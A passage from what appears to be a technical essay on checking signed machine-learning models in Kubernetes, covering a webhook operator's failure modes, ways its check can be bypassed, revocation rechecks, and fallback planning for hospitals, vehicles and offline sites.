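The operator may be down when Kubernetes tries to create a pod. Kubernetes contacts it through a webhook, a request sent to another program before the pod is created, and administrators choose what happens if there is no reply. If they choose to ignore the failure, the pod starts without the extra container and loads the model unchecked. If they choose to reject the pod, no labelled pod can start until the operator recovers. That can include replacements for crashed pods, so a fault in a small checking program could gradually take down the whole service. Running several copies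 of the operator on different machines makes this less likely. The operator's own pods must be exempt from the check, or it may be unable to restart.

People can also bypass the check. It applies only to pods with the label, so a developer who forgets the label gets an unchecked model with no warning. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. An administrator can close this gap with a separate rule that rejects any pod that uses the model storage without the label. Anyone who can edit the operator's settings could still change the expected signer to themselves, so the people who deploy models shouldn't have that permission. When it was introduced, the operator also supported only one set of validation settings in each namespace, the divisions that Kubernetes uses to separate teams, so a team that ran models from two producers would have had to put them in separate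 namespaces.

A common way to bypass a check is to leave it in warning mode. NVSentinel, a tool for clusters of GPU servers, has a policy that is meant to admit only images with valid provenance records. The program that checks the records, Sigstore's Policy Controller, could not read the newer version of the Sigstore bundle format they use. The developers therefore set the policy to log a warning and let every image through until an update was available. The records were valid, and anyone could verify them by hand. Enforcing the policy would have blocked every genuine image, so the decision is understandable, but in the meantime an image with no record would also have been admitted.

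Sigstore hopes to connect the model operator to the same Policy Controller, which would let Kubernetes reject a bad model before creating the pod. Before enabling enforcement, a company should confirm that the controller can read its producers' signatures. The company should also give any warning mode an end date and an owner, because temporary exceptions tend to last.

The last weakness is that the operator never repeats the check. Red Hat, which distributes the operator, describes it as validating signatures "at deployment time". A pod that started on Monday will still be running the same model on Friday, even if the producer revoked that model on Tuesday. After a crash inside the pod, the model server restarts without repeating the check, as with the download helper in KServe.

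A scheduled job can check the running models against the newest revocation list every hour. If a model is revoked, the job removes the model's pods and starts the approved fallback. If the result is "unknown", the job should leave the pods alone until the grace period ends and then replace them one at a time. The job needs its own monitoring because nothing visible happens if it stops. It can report each completed run to a separate system that raises an alarm after two hours without a report.

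### Safety-critical and offline systems

Refusing to run a model could sometimes hurt people. A hospital might use one to flag likely strokes on brain scans so that a doctor looks at those patients first. If the model stops at night because the revocation list has expired, a patient may wait longer for treatment. Suppose the hospital values the expected harm of a night without the model at $5 million and the harm of running a malicious one at $50 million. It should then stop the model only if the probability that it is malicious exceeds 0.1, so it should keep the model running through almost any outage.

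The better answer is to make refusal less dangerous. If a radiologist can read the scans in the usual order when the model is off, and the extra staff time costs $20,000, the threshold returns to 0.0004. A factory robot could switch to a simpler controller with fixed limits on its speed and reach. Engineers need to test these fallbacks regularly, because a backup that nobody has used for two years may not work. For systems with no adequate fallback, a stale list should trigger an urgent alarm and closer supervision instead of a shutdown.

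Timing matters even when a model is definitely revoked. Stopping the model that steers a vehicle at full speed could cause the accident that the revocation was meant to prevent. The vehicle should first reach a safe state, such as being parked, and then refuse to start its next trip. The hospital can likewise switch between patients. Until then, a known bad model is in control. Designers can limit what it can do, but they can't remove the risk. For example, a backdoor might be designed to act as soon as the vehicle begins to slow down.

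At an offline site, such as a ship or an isolated military network, the revocation list is always stale between deliveries, so a stale list is not evidence of an attack. The risk depends only on the chance that the producer has revoked the model since the last delivery. If the chance of revocation is 1 in 100,000 per day, the cumulative chance reaches the 0.0004 threshold after 40 days. A site with that threshold should therefore bring in a new list at least every 40 days.

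A producer could include a revocation list with each new model release, as the S/MIME format for signed email has long let senders do with messages. The site should accept the list only if its version is higher than the stored one and its date is recent, since someone who stole the signing key could attach a list from before the theft. This protects the site when it admits a model, but a revocation published the day after the ship sails won't reach it until the next delivery, unless someone on shore can send a few kilobytes by radio.
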